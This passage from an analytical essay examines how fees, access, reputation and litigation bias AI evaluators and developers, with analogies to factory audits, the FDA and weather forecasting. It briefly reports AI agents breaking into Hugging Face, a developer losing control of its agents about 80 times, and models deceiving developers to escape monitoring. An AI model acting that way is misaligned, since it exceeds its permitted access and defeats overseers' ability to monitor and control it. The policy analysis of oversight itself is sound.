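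Access can bias a tester's verdict even when the developer makes no threat. A tester that expects to ask for more access next year has a reason to avoid unnecessary quarrels, and it may come to misjudge some necessary ones as unnecessary. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR acknowledges that its work with unreleased models and its free use of computing power "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies".

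METR has nevertheless published findings unfavorable to AI companies, including criticism of Anthropic's risk reports. This is good evidence that dependence on access doesn't silence a tester, but weaker evidence that access has no effect, because outsiders can't tell whether METR softened other criticisms or decided not to pursue them.

### Other business and personal ties

Accenture's embedded evaluators are paid contractors, and Accenture has other business with their client, Anthropic. Anthropic (2025) announced an expanded partnership with Accenture nine months before choosing it as an evaluator. The two companies were forming a joint business group, and about 30,000 Accenture staff were to be trained on Claude to help other companies adopt it. According to NPR, neither company acknowledged the potential conflict of interest in its press release about the evaluation work.

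This kind of tie can matter more than the testing fee. In the invented example, the paid contractor gains 1 unit from a clean verdict and expects to lose 4 from a missed danger. If other work for the developer added 3 units to the gain, the contractor's threshold would reach 1, and it would never have a self-interested reason to issue a warning. A damaging report on Claude could hurt Accenture even if Anthropic never retaliated, because Accenture would be telling its customers to adopt a product that its own staff had called dangerous. However, a large company has more to lose from a scandal than a small one, which lowers its threshold.

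The research company Goodfire has commercial ties that could bias its assessment of OpenAI in opposite directions. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI chose it as an embedded evaluator in November 2026. If Anthropic still owns its stake, one of Goodfire's shareholders would benefit from bad news about OpenAI. But OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Zvi describes. Goodfire reportedly turned it down. A company that might later sell itself to OpenAI would have a reason to stay on good terms with it, and the main audience for Goodfire's assessment is OpenAI's researchers. Nothing public shows that either tie has affected Goodfire's work.

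Personal ties are common too. METR disclosed that it shares a research centre with some staff of AI companies, and that some people involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company employees. METR's November assessment of Anthropic also disclosed that one of the evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic at the time, as the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*.

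Evaluators may be drawn to jobs at the companies whose models they evaluate. According to Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median salary of an American professor in fields such as economics and philosophy, and a view of the company's unreleased work may be more tempting than the money. An evaluator who wants such a job has an interest in the company's goodwill that doesn't appear in their employer's accounts. The effect on a verdict isn't certain. Someone hoping to join a company's safety team might want to impress it by finding a real problem, but they would have less reason to publish a finding that embarrassed it.

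### The AEF-1 standard and its critics

Several outside testers have agreed on common rules to try to limit these conflicts. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, publishes AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Under AEF-1, a developer must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. A checklist covers details such as shareholdings and whether any evaluation staff also work for the developer or its direct competitors. METR, SecureBio and Transluce were early adopters.

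In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum went further with an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, which more than a hundred people signed. It asks developers to give evaluators the same access as their own highly privileged employees and to protect them from retaliation, including by continuing their funding after an unflattering report. It also says that each developer should bring in several organisations and let them explain publicly where they disagree, and that an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the developer. Read literally, that last condition would exclude Accenture from the job Anthropic had given it earlier the same month.

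Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 is full of loopholes. Its employment question covers only staff who "simultaneously work" for the developer or a competitor, so "No" would be a correct answer for the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic. The question also misses someone who left a developer last month. Medical and scientific journals commonly ask about recent interests as well as current ones, and *PNAS* asks about the past four years. Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 doesn't address the hope of future access or require evaluators to disclose their donors' stakes in AI companies.

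Bak-Coleman's objection to the donors is part of a broader criticism. His *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) maps the connections between AI companies, charities and members of the forum. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. He asks how people would feel if oil companies and their investors had similar links to the organisations that monitor pollution.

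The map shows that the ties exist, but not which way they bias a verdict. A donor with shares in Anthropic might prefer reassuring reports about it, but the same donor may have given the money out of fear of AI and so prefer alarming ones. Bak-Coleman is mainly concerned with whether the public can trust such evaluators, and bias in either direction would be a reason not to.

Evaluators have several answers to these criticisms. METR refuses fees, which removes one part of B but not the value of access or free computing. METR also controls its own conclusions. The four companies in its 2026 assessment of risks from internal AI agents could decide which non-public evidence it disclosed but "had no editorial control", according to a summary by METR (2026). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of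 Anthropic, said METR had "complete independence" to reach its own conclusions about his company. Editorial control protects a finding once the evaluator has made it, but does less to protect the evaluator's judgment while it is deciding what to investigate and how to interpret doubtful evidence.

The best argument for tolerating some ties between evaluators and AI companies is that qualified people are scarce. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that anyone with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies. Only a few dozen evaluation organisations exist worldwide, and METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that METR struggles to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Strict rules on past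 employment could leave the field with independent testers who miss dangers because they don't know where to look. But scarcity doesn't make these ties harmless, and the checklist should still include pending job offers.

Gujarat had strict rules on paper too. Each audit team could inspect at most 15 factories a year, no auditor could work for the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could revoke auditors' licences for false reports. Nearly a third of audits still gave a false impression of compliance. AEF-1 asks for more disclosure than the Gujarat rules did, but so far AI evaluation has nothing like the back-checks. The closest thing is probably the letter's proposal that several evaluators examine the same developer and publish their disagreements. If one evaluator misses a danger that another finds, outsiders can at least see that something went wrong.

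Several proposals would also change the payments. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods when people move between auditing and industry. Anthropic thinks money for evaluators should eventually come from "pooled or government sources", according to a blog post quoted by CNBC. A pool would resemble Gujarat's central fund. It would help less if developers could still choose their own testers, because they might never invite one known for being difficult.

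### Government institutes

A government institute doesn't need fees from developers, but it may need their cooperation. When the US institute first arranged for the company Scale AI to test models with jointly developed methods, developers could choose whether to take part and whether to share the results with the government, according to Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*. An institute that relies on voluntary access has much the same reason as METR to stay on good terms with developers.

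However, governments can also put pressure on developers by holding back their products. Hashim reported that in June 2026 the White House told OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6's public release because of concerns about hacking, and that officials approved its early customers one by one. A model called Fable had been blocked earlier that month over similar concerns. Two White House offices, rather than CAISI, reportedly made the decision on GPT-5.6. A developer that knows the government can hold back its products is less free to punish a government tester by withdrawing access, so B should be smaller than in a purely voluntary system.

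Industrial policy raises B again. By late September President Trump was praising AI executives for "tremendous self-policing" and had asked them to sign a voluntary agreement. CNBC described him as unwilling to impede an industry that was driving the economy and the stock market. Officials at an institute may not share that view, but their superiors do, and those superiors control the institute's budget. A warning about an American model could create a problem for them as well as for the developer.

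CAISI's incentives change when the model is Chinese. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance and were easier to manipulate into doing harm. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, presented the findings as proof that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. The evaluation also measured how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives, a test on which American models were always likely to do better.

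DeepSeek's safeguards may well have been as weak as CAISI reported. But CAISI had little to lose from a false alarm about a Chinese company, and its political superiors welcomed the warning, so B was probably negative here. In the invented example, the government institute's threshold is already 0.03, and gaining one unit from a warning would lower it to zero. The result would be more convincing if CAISI had published an equally prominent comparison in which an American model did badly, or if an institute in a country with less at stake had repeated the tests.

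### When a warning is good for business

Some critics think developers gain from warnings about their own models. Some say frightening claims are advertising, since a model that could help break into a bank must be very capable. Others say large developers exaggerate the danger to obtain regulations that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected this, replying that startups were among the company's most important customers and that the California safety law it had supported exempted smaller developers.

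In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht makes the advertising argument more specific and extends it to evaluators. Results showing that a model can do some "new, crazy, scary thing" attract the press and social media. A headline about a model deceiving its users works almost as well whether the model did so in 1% of trials or 50%, so an evaluator gains little attention from measuring the rate carefully. Developers also benefit, because a test that finds an OpenAI model capable of elaborate scheming supports OpenAI's claim to be making progress towards human-level AI. Developers can encourage such findings through the access they give evaluators and the results they feature in their system cards.

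Funding may add to this pull. Leicht points out that many prominent evaluators share donors with groups that campaign for governments to require evaluations. The more dangerous AI looks, the stronger the case for hiring evaluators. CNBC reported that METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. METR's findings may have helped it raise this money, but the growing power of the models and the year's security incidents may have helped too, so the increase doesn't show that alarming findings attract funding.

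The advertising argument explains why a developer might report impressive capabilities, but not why it would judge its model too dangerous to release. The most useful report for marketing would describe remarkable abilities and conclude that the model's safeguards are good enough. A developer with that incentive might overstate what its model can do and understate the chance that someone will get past the safeguards. It could then raise a false alarm about the model's abilities while missing a danger in the product that customers use.

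Developers probably also risk more by issuing warnings now than they did when Leicht wrote. He complained that alarming results had no tangible effect on whether companies released their models. If that was so, a frightening finding brought publicity and put little revenue at risk. After the White House held back GPT-5.6, a developer had to consider that the same finding might cost it weeks of sales. The advertising theory also doesn't easily explain why Anthropic redacted details of how AI was speeding up its research. A company trying to impress investors before going public might be expected to publish those details, although McCandlish gave commercial secrecy as one of his reasons for withholding them.

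### The likely sign of B

For an in-house team, B is probably positive and larger in absolute terms than for anyone else, because the developer receives the revenue from a release. It should be largest just before a launch or when a competitor is close behind. Publicity from a scary finding may offset some of B, and could outweigh it when a warning wouldn't delay anything, for example with an early research version that the company doesn't intend to sell.

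B is also positive for most paid contractors, and it depends more on the contractor's whole relationship with the developer than on the fee for one test. Accenture's B is therefore likely to be larger than that of a specialist doing a single job. The exception is a contractor whose owners or other clients compete with the developer, because it might profit from giving a warning.

The direction of bias is less clear for unpaid testers. Their access gives them a reason to be agreeable, but alarming findings may bring donations and public attention. These pressures could affect different parts of the work, so a tester might choose to study the most frightening capabilities and then word its conclusions about a company carefully. The criticisms METR has published suggest that its bias is modest, whichever direction it runs.

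For a government institute, the sign of B probably depends on which country the model comes from. For a domestic model, B is positive if the institute needs the developer's cooperation or its government wants the industry to grow quickly. This B shrinks as the government gains the power to demand access. For a model from a rival country, B is probably negative.

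## How reputation rewards caution or reassurance

Evaluators care what people think of them, even when no fee or access is at stake. An evaluator known for good judgment finds it easier to recruit staff, raise money and get ministers to listen. Concern for reputation can push evaluators toward either caution or reassurance, depending on who is watching, which errors those people can see, and what they can withhold from an evaluator that disappoints them.

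In the threshold formula, an audience that punishes missed dangers lowers the warning threshold, and one that punishes false alarms raises it. The paid contractor in the invented example has a threshold of 0.57. If bad press added 10 units to the contractor's expected loss from a missed danger, the threshold would fall to 0.24. If scorn from colleagues instead added 10 units to the expected loss from a false alarm, the threshold would rise to 0.82. With both additions, it would be 0.52, close to the original 0.57.

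### A drug regulator after a scandal

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) models it as an agency that guards its reputation for keeping consumers safe. Much of that reputation comes from the FDA's decision not to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects abroad. In 1962 Congress gave the FDA much wider discretion, partly because of that decision. Such a reputation wins an agency public support, protects it from political attack and helps it keep good staff.

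An approval is hard to take back, whereas an agency that waits can gather more evidence. In Carpenter's model, the FDA therefore holds off for a while even after a drug's apparent benefits exceed its apparent danger. Some waiting is good for society too, but it becomes excessive if the agency worries more about embarrassment than about patients who go without treatment. Some critics think this happened. A commentary quoted in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Drug Approvals and Deadly Delays* argues that when Frances Kelsey was honoured for holding up thalidomide, her fellow reviewers learned that there was "no credit to be gained" for lives saved by acting quickly. The institute campaigns against regulation, so it has an interest in stressing the harm caused by delay.

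People harmed by delay can also put pressure on a regulator. Carpenter gives the example of AIDS patients, whose organised demands made it politically damaging for the FDA to wait. Carpenter and Ting, in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007), observe that consumer safety groups may care most about bad approvals and disease advocacy groups about delays. Critics of bad approvals can point to the painkiller Vioxx, which the FDA approved and one of its scientists linked to between 27,000 and 55,000 deaths. Critics of delay cite an estimate that the late arrival of one beta-blocker, a type of heart drug, led to over 10,000 American deaths a year. Carpenter and Ting point out that nobody had confirmed the beta-blocker estimate with rigorous statistics.

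A regulator's record also depends on what companies send it. In Carpenter and Ting's model, companies know more about their products than the regulator does, and they consider its likely response when deciding when to apply for approval. Carpenter and Ting also examine 1,071 drugs that the FDA approved over about 25 years, 6% of which later left the market in at least one other developed country. Among experienced companies' drugs that had spent a long time in development, those from the most experienced companies were the least likely to be in that 6%. A regulator's record may therefore look good partly because careful companies bring it good products. An AI evaluator's record will likewise depend on which models developers let it test, and when.

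### Regulators that avoid complaints

Reputation can also make a regulator too lenient, even if it takes no bribes and its staff don't hope for jobs in the industry. Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, models regulators who set prices for electricity companies. They want to make the right decision, but they also want their peers and future employers to think they are able. A regulator should be tough on a company whose costs have fallen and generous to one whose costs have risen. The company knows its costs, but the regulator gets only an imperfect signal of them, which is more accurate the abler the regulator is.

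The company complains in public when a regulator is wrongly tough and keeps quiet when it is wrongly generous, so peers can judge only the tough decisions. Suppose that half of all regulators are able, that able ones read the costs correctly 90% of the time and weak ones 60%, and that they all follow their signals. After a generous decision, peers still put the chance that the regulator is able at 50%. After a tough decision, they put it at 60% if the decision was right and 20% if it was wrong. A weak regulator averages 44% when it is tough, so it protects its reputation better by being generous. An able one averages 56%, so its reputation gives it no reason to be generous.

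If weak regulators were always generous, their peers would take any tough decision as proof of ability, which would give weak regulators a reason to be tough. If they care enough about their reputations, they are therefore tough some of the time, but less often than their signals suggest they should be, so decisions are too generous overall.

The bias reverses if critics attack only decisions that are too generous, as victims and journalists tend to do after a scandal. Weak regulators then protect themselves by being tough. An agency that is soft on a vocal industry and one that is severe after a disaster may both be avoiding the complaints they expect. In Leaver's model, concern for reputation does harm only when complaints are one-sided, and there is no bias when outsiders learn about every error or about none.

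Leaver tested the theory on 99 electricity companies in 39 American states between 1982 and 1990. She reasoned that commissioners with short terms would worry more about their next job and so start fewer price reviews when companies' costs were falling. If companies were buying influence instead, longer terms should have meant fewer reviews, because corrupt relationships would have had more time to develop. Five states changed the length of their commissioners' terms during this period, and their average term fell from 6.6 years to 4.8. The share of companies facing a new review in those states dropped from 64% to 5%, compared with a drop from 57% to 25% in states that kept terms of six years or more.

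Her regressions, which control for other differences between states, show the same pattern. A six-year term rather than a five-year one raised the chance of a review by about 12 percentage points where costs had fallen most, and made no difference where they had risen most. This is good evidence against the idea that companies bought influence, but weaker evidence that commissioners feared criticism. Commissioners with longer terms may have learned the job better, and the records often don't show whether the company or the commission asked for the review.

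AI developers resemble Leaver's electricity companies. A developer knows more about its model than an outside tester, so it can rebut a false alarm in public, but it has little reason to announce that a tester missed a danger. Leaver's remedies include giving a voice to groups with the opposite interest and publicising regulators' good decisions as well as their mistakes. She also suggests appointing fewer mid-career professionals, who tend to care a lot about their peers' opinions and their next job. That would be hard to do in AI evaluation because qualified people are scarce.

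### Why forecasters might exaggerate the chance of rain

Weather forecasters find out within hours whether they were right, so their bias is much easier to measure than a regulator's. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, compared 169,163 forecasts for 42 American locations with what happened. When The Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of same-day rain, it rained only 5.5% of the time. Its same-day forecasts of 40% to 90% were about right.

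A popular explanation is that the public complains about only one kind of mistake. In *Accuracy versus perceived accuracy*, Cook (2012) writes that people curse the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins their picnic but barely notice a false alarm. A commercial forecaster can therefore please its audience by exaggerating small chances of rain.

Bickel and Kim suggest another cause, software that could have raised small chances of rain without anyone intending it. The Weather Channel's forecasters didn't edit the probabilities directly. They changed the description of the weather, perhaps from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a computer program adjusted the numbers to fit. The program counted any chance of rain up to 29% as a dry forecast and seemed to treat all dry forecasts as nearly equivalent.

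A larger study makes the popular explanation, that fear of complaints leads commercial forecasters to exaggerate the chance of rain, less convincing as a general rule. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) examined almost 13 million forecasts from 734 weather stations. The Weather Channel still predicted too much rain one day ahead, but too little three to seven days ahead. CustomWeather predicted too little at every range, even though it is also a commercial company. So did the government's National Weather Service, partly because it usually didn't display chances below 20%, which the researchers counted as zero.

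There is better evidence that The Weather Channel cared about appearances when it avoided forecasting a 50% chance of rain. It believed people would take that forecast as an admission of ignorance. Avoiding it made the forecasts worse, because 50% was more than twice the usual chance of rain and therefore informative. AI evaluators may feel a similar pressure to sound decisive when their evidence is mixed, which could add to either kind of error.

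### Developers and the lesson of GPT-2

A developer's reputation depends on regulators and safety researchers, who want to see that it looks hard for problems, and on customers, who want a product they can rely on. A developer can satisfy both groups by reporting a problem it has already fixed, which earns credit for candour without frightening many buyers, but reporting an unsolved problem is riskier.

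Developers also have to consider how a warning will look if nothing bad happens. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of fairly convincing text. OpenAI published a small version but withheld the full one, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It called this an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. Journalists were less careful and wrote headlines calling the model too dangerous to release. Many researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity or of making it harder for others to check its work.

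OpenAI released larger versions in stages, in May and August. Also in August, two young researchers from Brown University published their own model, the same size as the one OpenAI was still withholding. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That lack of evidence didn't prove the full model harmless, since only the smaller versions had been widely available. But the full model has been free to download for years without causing the wave of abuse that OpenAI feared, so the warning looks excessive in hindsight. Defenders of the warning can reply that the delay did little harm and gave the field some practice for more capable models.

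The main harm to OpenAI from its warning about GPT-2 was ridicule, and critics still bring up the model when a developer calls a new one dangerous. But the researchers who mocked the warning controlled little that OpenAI needed. Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company in July 2019, halfway through the staged release. Despite the ridicule, OpenAI kept its next model, GPT-3, on its own servers in 2020, although by then it also had a commercial reason to do so. The episode probably hurt other people too, because a warning that later looks silly makes the next one easier to dismiss, whoever gives it.

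### Outside testers and the charge of muted warnings

Outside testers have at least four audiences. Developers often see findings before publication and can withhold access. Funders and policymakers mostly see the published conclusions and can withhold money and attention. Other researchers read the methods closely and can withhold respect. These peers are likely to criticize a tester that exaggerates a result, since looking for flaws in each other's experiments is part of their job. They are less likely to criticize it for missing a danger that nobody has found yet. Peers may therefore make testers more careful about false alarms than about missed dangers.

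Some campaigners who fear that AI could cause human extinction accuse evaluation groups of avoiding the subject. They searched the groups' websites for the word "extinction" and found no results for the UK institute, one for Apollo Research and two for METR. They argue that many people who work for or fund these groups worry about extinction but don't want to say so publicly, and that policymakers take their silence as a sign that nothing is urgent. They blame this silence on the testers' need for access and their friendships with company staff. They also object that testing models one at a time puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, because developers can carry on until somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous.

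The word count is weak evidence. METR's description of its mission, for example, refers to the risk of a "global catastrophe", which is not reassuring language. The best reply to the broader charge is that no existing test can measure the chance of extinction. A tester that gave an estimate anyway would be claiming more than it knew, and ministers who thought the claim far-fetched might then ignore its findings about hacking or biological weapons. Defenders add that governments can't enforce limits on dangerous models until reliable tests for them exist, and they credit evaluators with helping to get the first AI safety laws passed.

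This reply justifies leaving extinction out of a test report, but not letting readers think the testers aren't worried, if they are. A report that a model failed every dangerous task can be accurate and still reassure people more than its writers intended.

Some people thought METR had audited early versions of GPT-4 and Claude, but METR explained that these were informal pilots and provided no meaningful oversight. It had not tested the final version of GPT-4 and could not retrain the model. It had also worked under non-disclosure agreements, with no right to report its findings to anyone outside the companies. METR therefore stayed silent about those models because of its contracts, whatever it thought about its reputation.

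Disclaimers like this are honest and useful, but they also protect the tester. METR is hard to blame for missing a danger in a model it never claimed to have audited. The UK institute has similar protection because it states that it doesn't aim to designate any system as "safe". In the formula, such disclaimers reduce L_M and so raise the warning threshold, unless readers heed them and stop treating the absence of a warning as a verdict that the model is safe.

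### Government institutes and changing ministers

A government institute needs the goodwill of ministers, who can change its budget, leaders and name. In February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. Days later, the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June, the US government dropped "safety" from its own institute's name, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

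The institutes' work may have changed less than their new names suggested. In *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models* (Frazier, Knight and Patja, 2025), Knight, a former senior policy adviser at the US institute, said she hadn't seen any shift in what the institutes around the world were working on. The US institute had concentrated from the start on national security and public safety, including weapons of mass destruction, hacking and the use of AI to develop more AI. It had also presented safety as good for business, on the theory that people adopt technology they trust. But Knight was speaking before the US institute's name changed. An institute can also keep testing for the same dangers while demanding stronger evidence before it warns about them.

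CAISI, as the American institute was now called, was still testing American models when it published its critical report on DeepSeek in September 2025. That same month, OpenAI disclosed that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI had fixed. The public therefore heard about DeepSeek's weaknesses from the government, but heard about OpenAI's from OpenAI, after it had fixed them. This contrast is only weak evidence of political pressure. An institute whose ministers prefer bad news about foreign models might well act this way, but it is also normal practice in computer security to tell a cooperative company about a flaw privately and let it make repairs first.

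Ministers' preferences can change faster than an institute's staff or methods. In June 2026 the administration that had removed "safety" from the institute's name held back GPT-5.6. By late September the president was praising the industry for policing itself. A warning about an American model would probably have been more welcome in June than a year earlier or three months later, even with the same evidence.

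## Which errors can bring a lawsuit or a fine

Ridicule over GPT-2 did OpenAI little lasting harm, but a court can make a company pay or change how it works. In the threshold formula, the risk of a lawsuit over a missed danger adds to L_M, and the risk of one over a false alarm to L_F. The two risks are rarely equal, because a hospital can show a judge what it lost when a model broke into its network, while people who would have benefited from a model that its developer held back usually can't show their loss.

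### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face and several other incidents. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he argues that the break-in was foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

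Bonta makes two legal claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. He first alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about the safety of its testing. California doesn't have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone, only that its statements were likely to mislead. He also alleges that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning it harms a considerable number of people. On this claim, California argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

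The state wants court orders changing OpenAI's practices, the return of money and profits gained through the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of the 80 or so times that OpenAI admits losing control of its agents counted as one violation, each defendant would owe about $200,000, a small sum for OpenAI. But California's courts can count every misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation.

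OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seems to single the company out over a problem every major AI developer has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to the technical reports OpenAI had published since the attack and to its stronger safeguards, and denied that the company had stonewalled Bonta's investigation. No court has ruled on either claim.

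The suit could also make errors more visible. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), Stanford law professor Daniel Ho says that discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, might produce a fuller account of what happened. A settlement before trial could keep much of that evidence private.

One of Bonta's complaints is that OpenAI removes safeguards from its models while experimenting with them. Evaluators often have to remove them to find out what a model can do. At a press conference quoted in NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), Bonta told companies not to "build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards". A developer could comply by isolating its tests better or by testing less aggressively, but less aggressive testing would make missed dangers more likely.

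### Fines under AI laws

California also has a frontier AI law, SB 53, which places its main duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation, and only the attorney general can sue (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*).

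A wrong verdict isn't itself a violation. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts good-faith statements that are reasonable under the circumstances. An in-house team that follows its company's framework, runs honest but weak tests and clears a dangerous model has probably not broken the law. The ban also covers statements that exaggerate danger, but a mistaken warning will usually qualify for the exemption, and an attorney general would have little reason to pursue it anyway.

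Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. They cut the maximum fine from $10 million, added the good-faith exemption and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Developers must now report losing control of a model mainly if someone dies or is injured. They must also report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. The maximum fine is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company with the full set of duties.

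New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, explain that the state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and private citizens can't sue under the act. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, New York cut the fines to a tenth of their original amounts.

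Laws like these can give developers a reason to classify fewer models as dangerous, because that classification brings more legally binding commitments. In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model that it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk, its first model to get that rating. A watchdog group, the Midas Project, then claimed that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments, which SB 53 had made legally binding, when it launched the model, Fortune (2026) reported. Fewer of those commitments would have applied if OpenAI had given the model a lower rating. It is also hard to prove that a doubtful classification is misleading.

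The European Union's AI Act deals with this better because it requires developers of the most capable models to test them, including with simulated attacks, and to reduce the risks they find. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, 3% would be $300 million, which is 300 times the Californian maximum for one violation. The Commission can also fine a developer that refuses to let it evaluate a model.

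SpaceXAI is suing to overturn a different Californian law, which requires companies to summarise their training data, arguing that it violates free speech. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear an appeals court ruling could undermine AI disclosure rules in general.

### Selling shares to the public

Anthropic's planned public offering exposes it to another kind of lawsuit. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in such an offering can sue if the company's registration statement misstated or left out an important fact. They don't have to prove that the company was dishonest or even careless. But they can recover money only if the shares lose value, so they are much more likely to sue over a danger the company understated than over one it exaggerated.

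Companies respond by listing every risk they can think of. In November 2026 Anthropic amended its registration statement to warn that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. Such a warning is easy to give because it doesn't concern any particular model and won't delay a release.

Investors can also sue a company that describes a danger as hypothetical after it has appeared. In 2018 Google found a flaw in its social network, Google+, that had exposed users' private data. Its parent company, Alphabet, told investors that its risks hadn't materially changed. In 2021 a US appeals court allowed shareholders to sue under a related securities law, and Alphabet later paid $350 million to settle. An AI developer that sells shares could face a similar claim if its in-house team has found a serious danger and it still describes that danger as hypothetical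 in its filings.

### A lawsuit over slowing down

Caution can also bring a lawsuit, at least when competitors agree on it. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported him the same day. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported that four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued all four companies six days later. The subscribers argue that an illegal agreement to slow down would make their subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent other paying customers nationwide.

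The subscribers will have to prove that the companies had an agreement. Similar statements on the same day aren't enough if each company was making its own decision. The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down by itself for safety, according to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws': Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Google face lawsuit over 'illegal agreement'*. Their lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI could kill everyone if the companies are left to control safety through private deals.

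An in-house team that warns about its own company's model therefore has little to fear from this suit. But the suit makes it riskier for developers to agree on a joint pause or a shared danger threshold. Such an agreement would reduce B, the benefit of a clean verdict, because a developer loses less by delaying a model when its competitors are waiting too. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow some safety conversations, but OpenAI's Sam Altman said companies didn't need to wait for one. American antitrust law lets successful plaintiffs collect three times their losses, so even a weak case may make companies' lawyers nervous.

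### When it is safer not to know

Evaluators usually write down the dangers they find, and those records can become evidence. California's suit drew partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, NPR reported. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, Florida's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, accuses the company of ignoring and suppressing internal safety warnings. Several nonprofits sued five AI developers in November 2026. Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), quotes the companies' warnings at length and cites Anthropic's statement about insurance and Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future will go very badly.

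Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite explain in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985) how a rule meant to inform buyers can discourage testing. In their model, a seller doesn't know its product's quality but can learn it by testing, and buyers can't tell whether the seller has tested.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all products are safe. Buyers would pay $100 for a product they knew to be safe, $20 for one they knew to be dangerous, and $60 if they didn't know which it was. The test is free.

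If sellers had no duty to disclose test results and buyers paid $60 to a seller that said nothing, the seller could test in secret, publish a good result to get $100 and hide a bad one to get $60. Buyers would realise this and treat silence as a bad sign, so the price for a silent seller would fall to $20. A seller that hadn't tested would also get only $20, because it couldn't prove that it had nothing to hide. It would do better to test and publish, which brings in $60 on average. Every seller would therefore test, and buyers would learn the truth without any law requiring disclosure.

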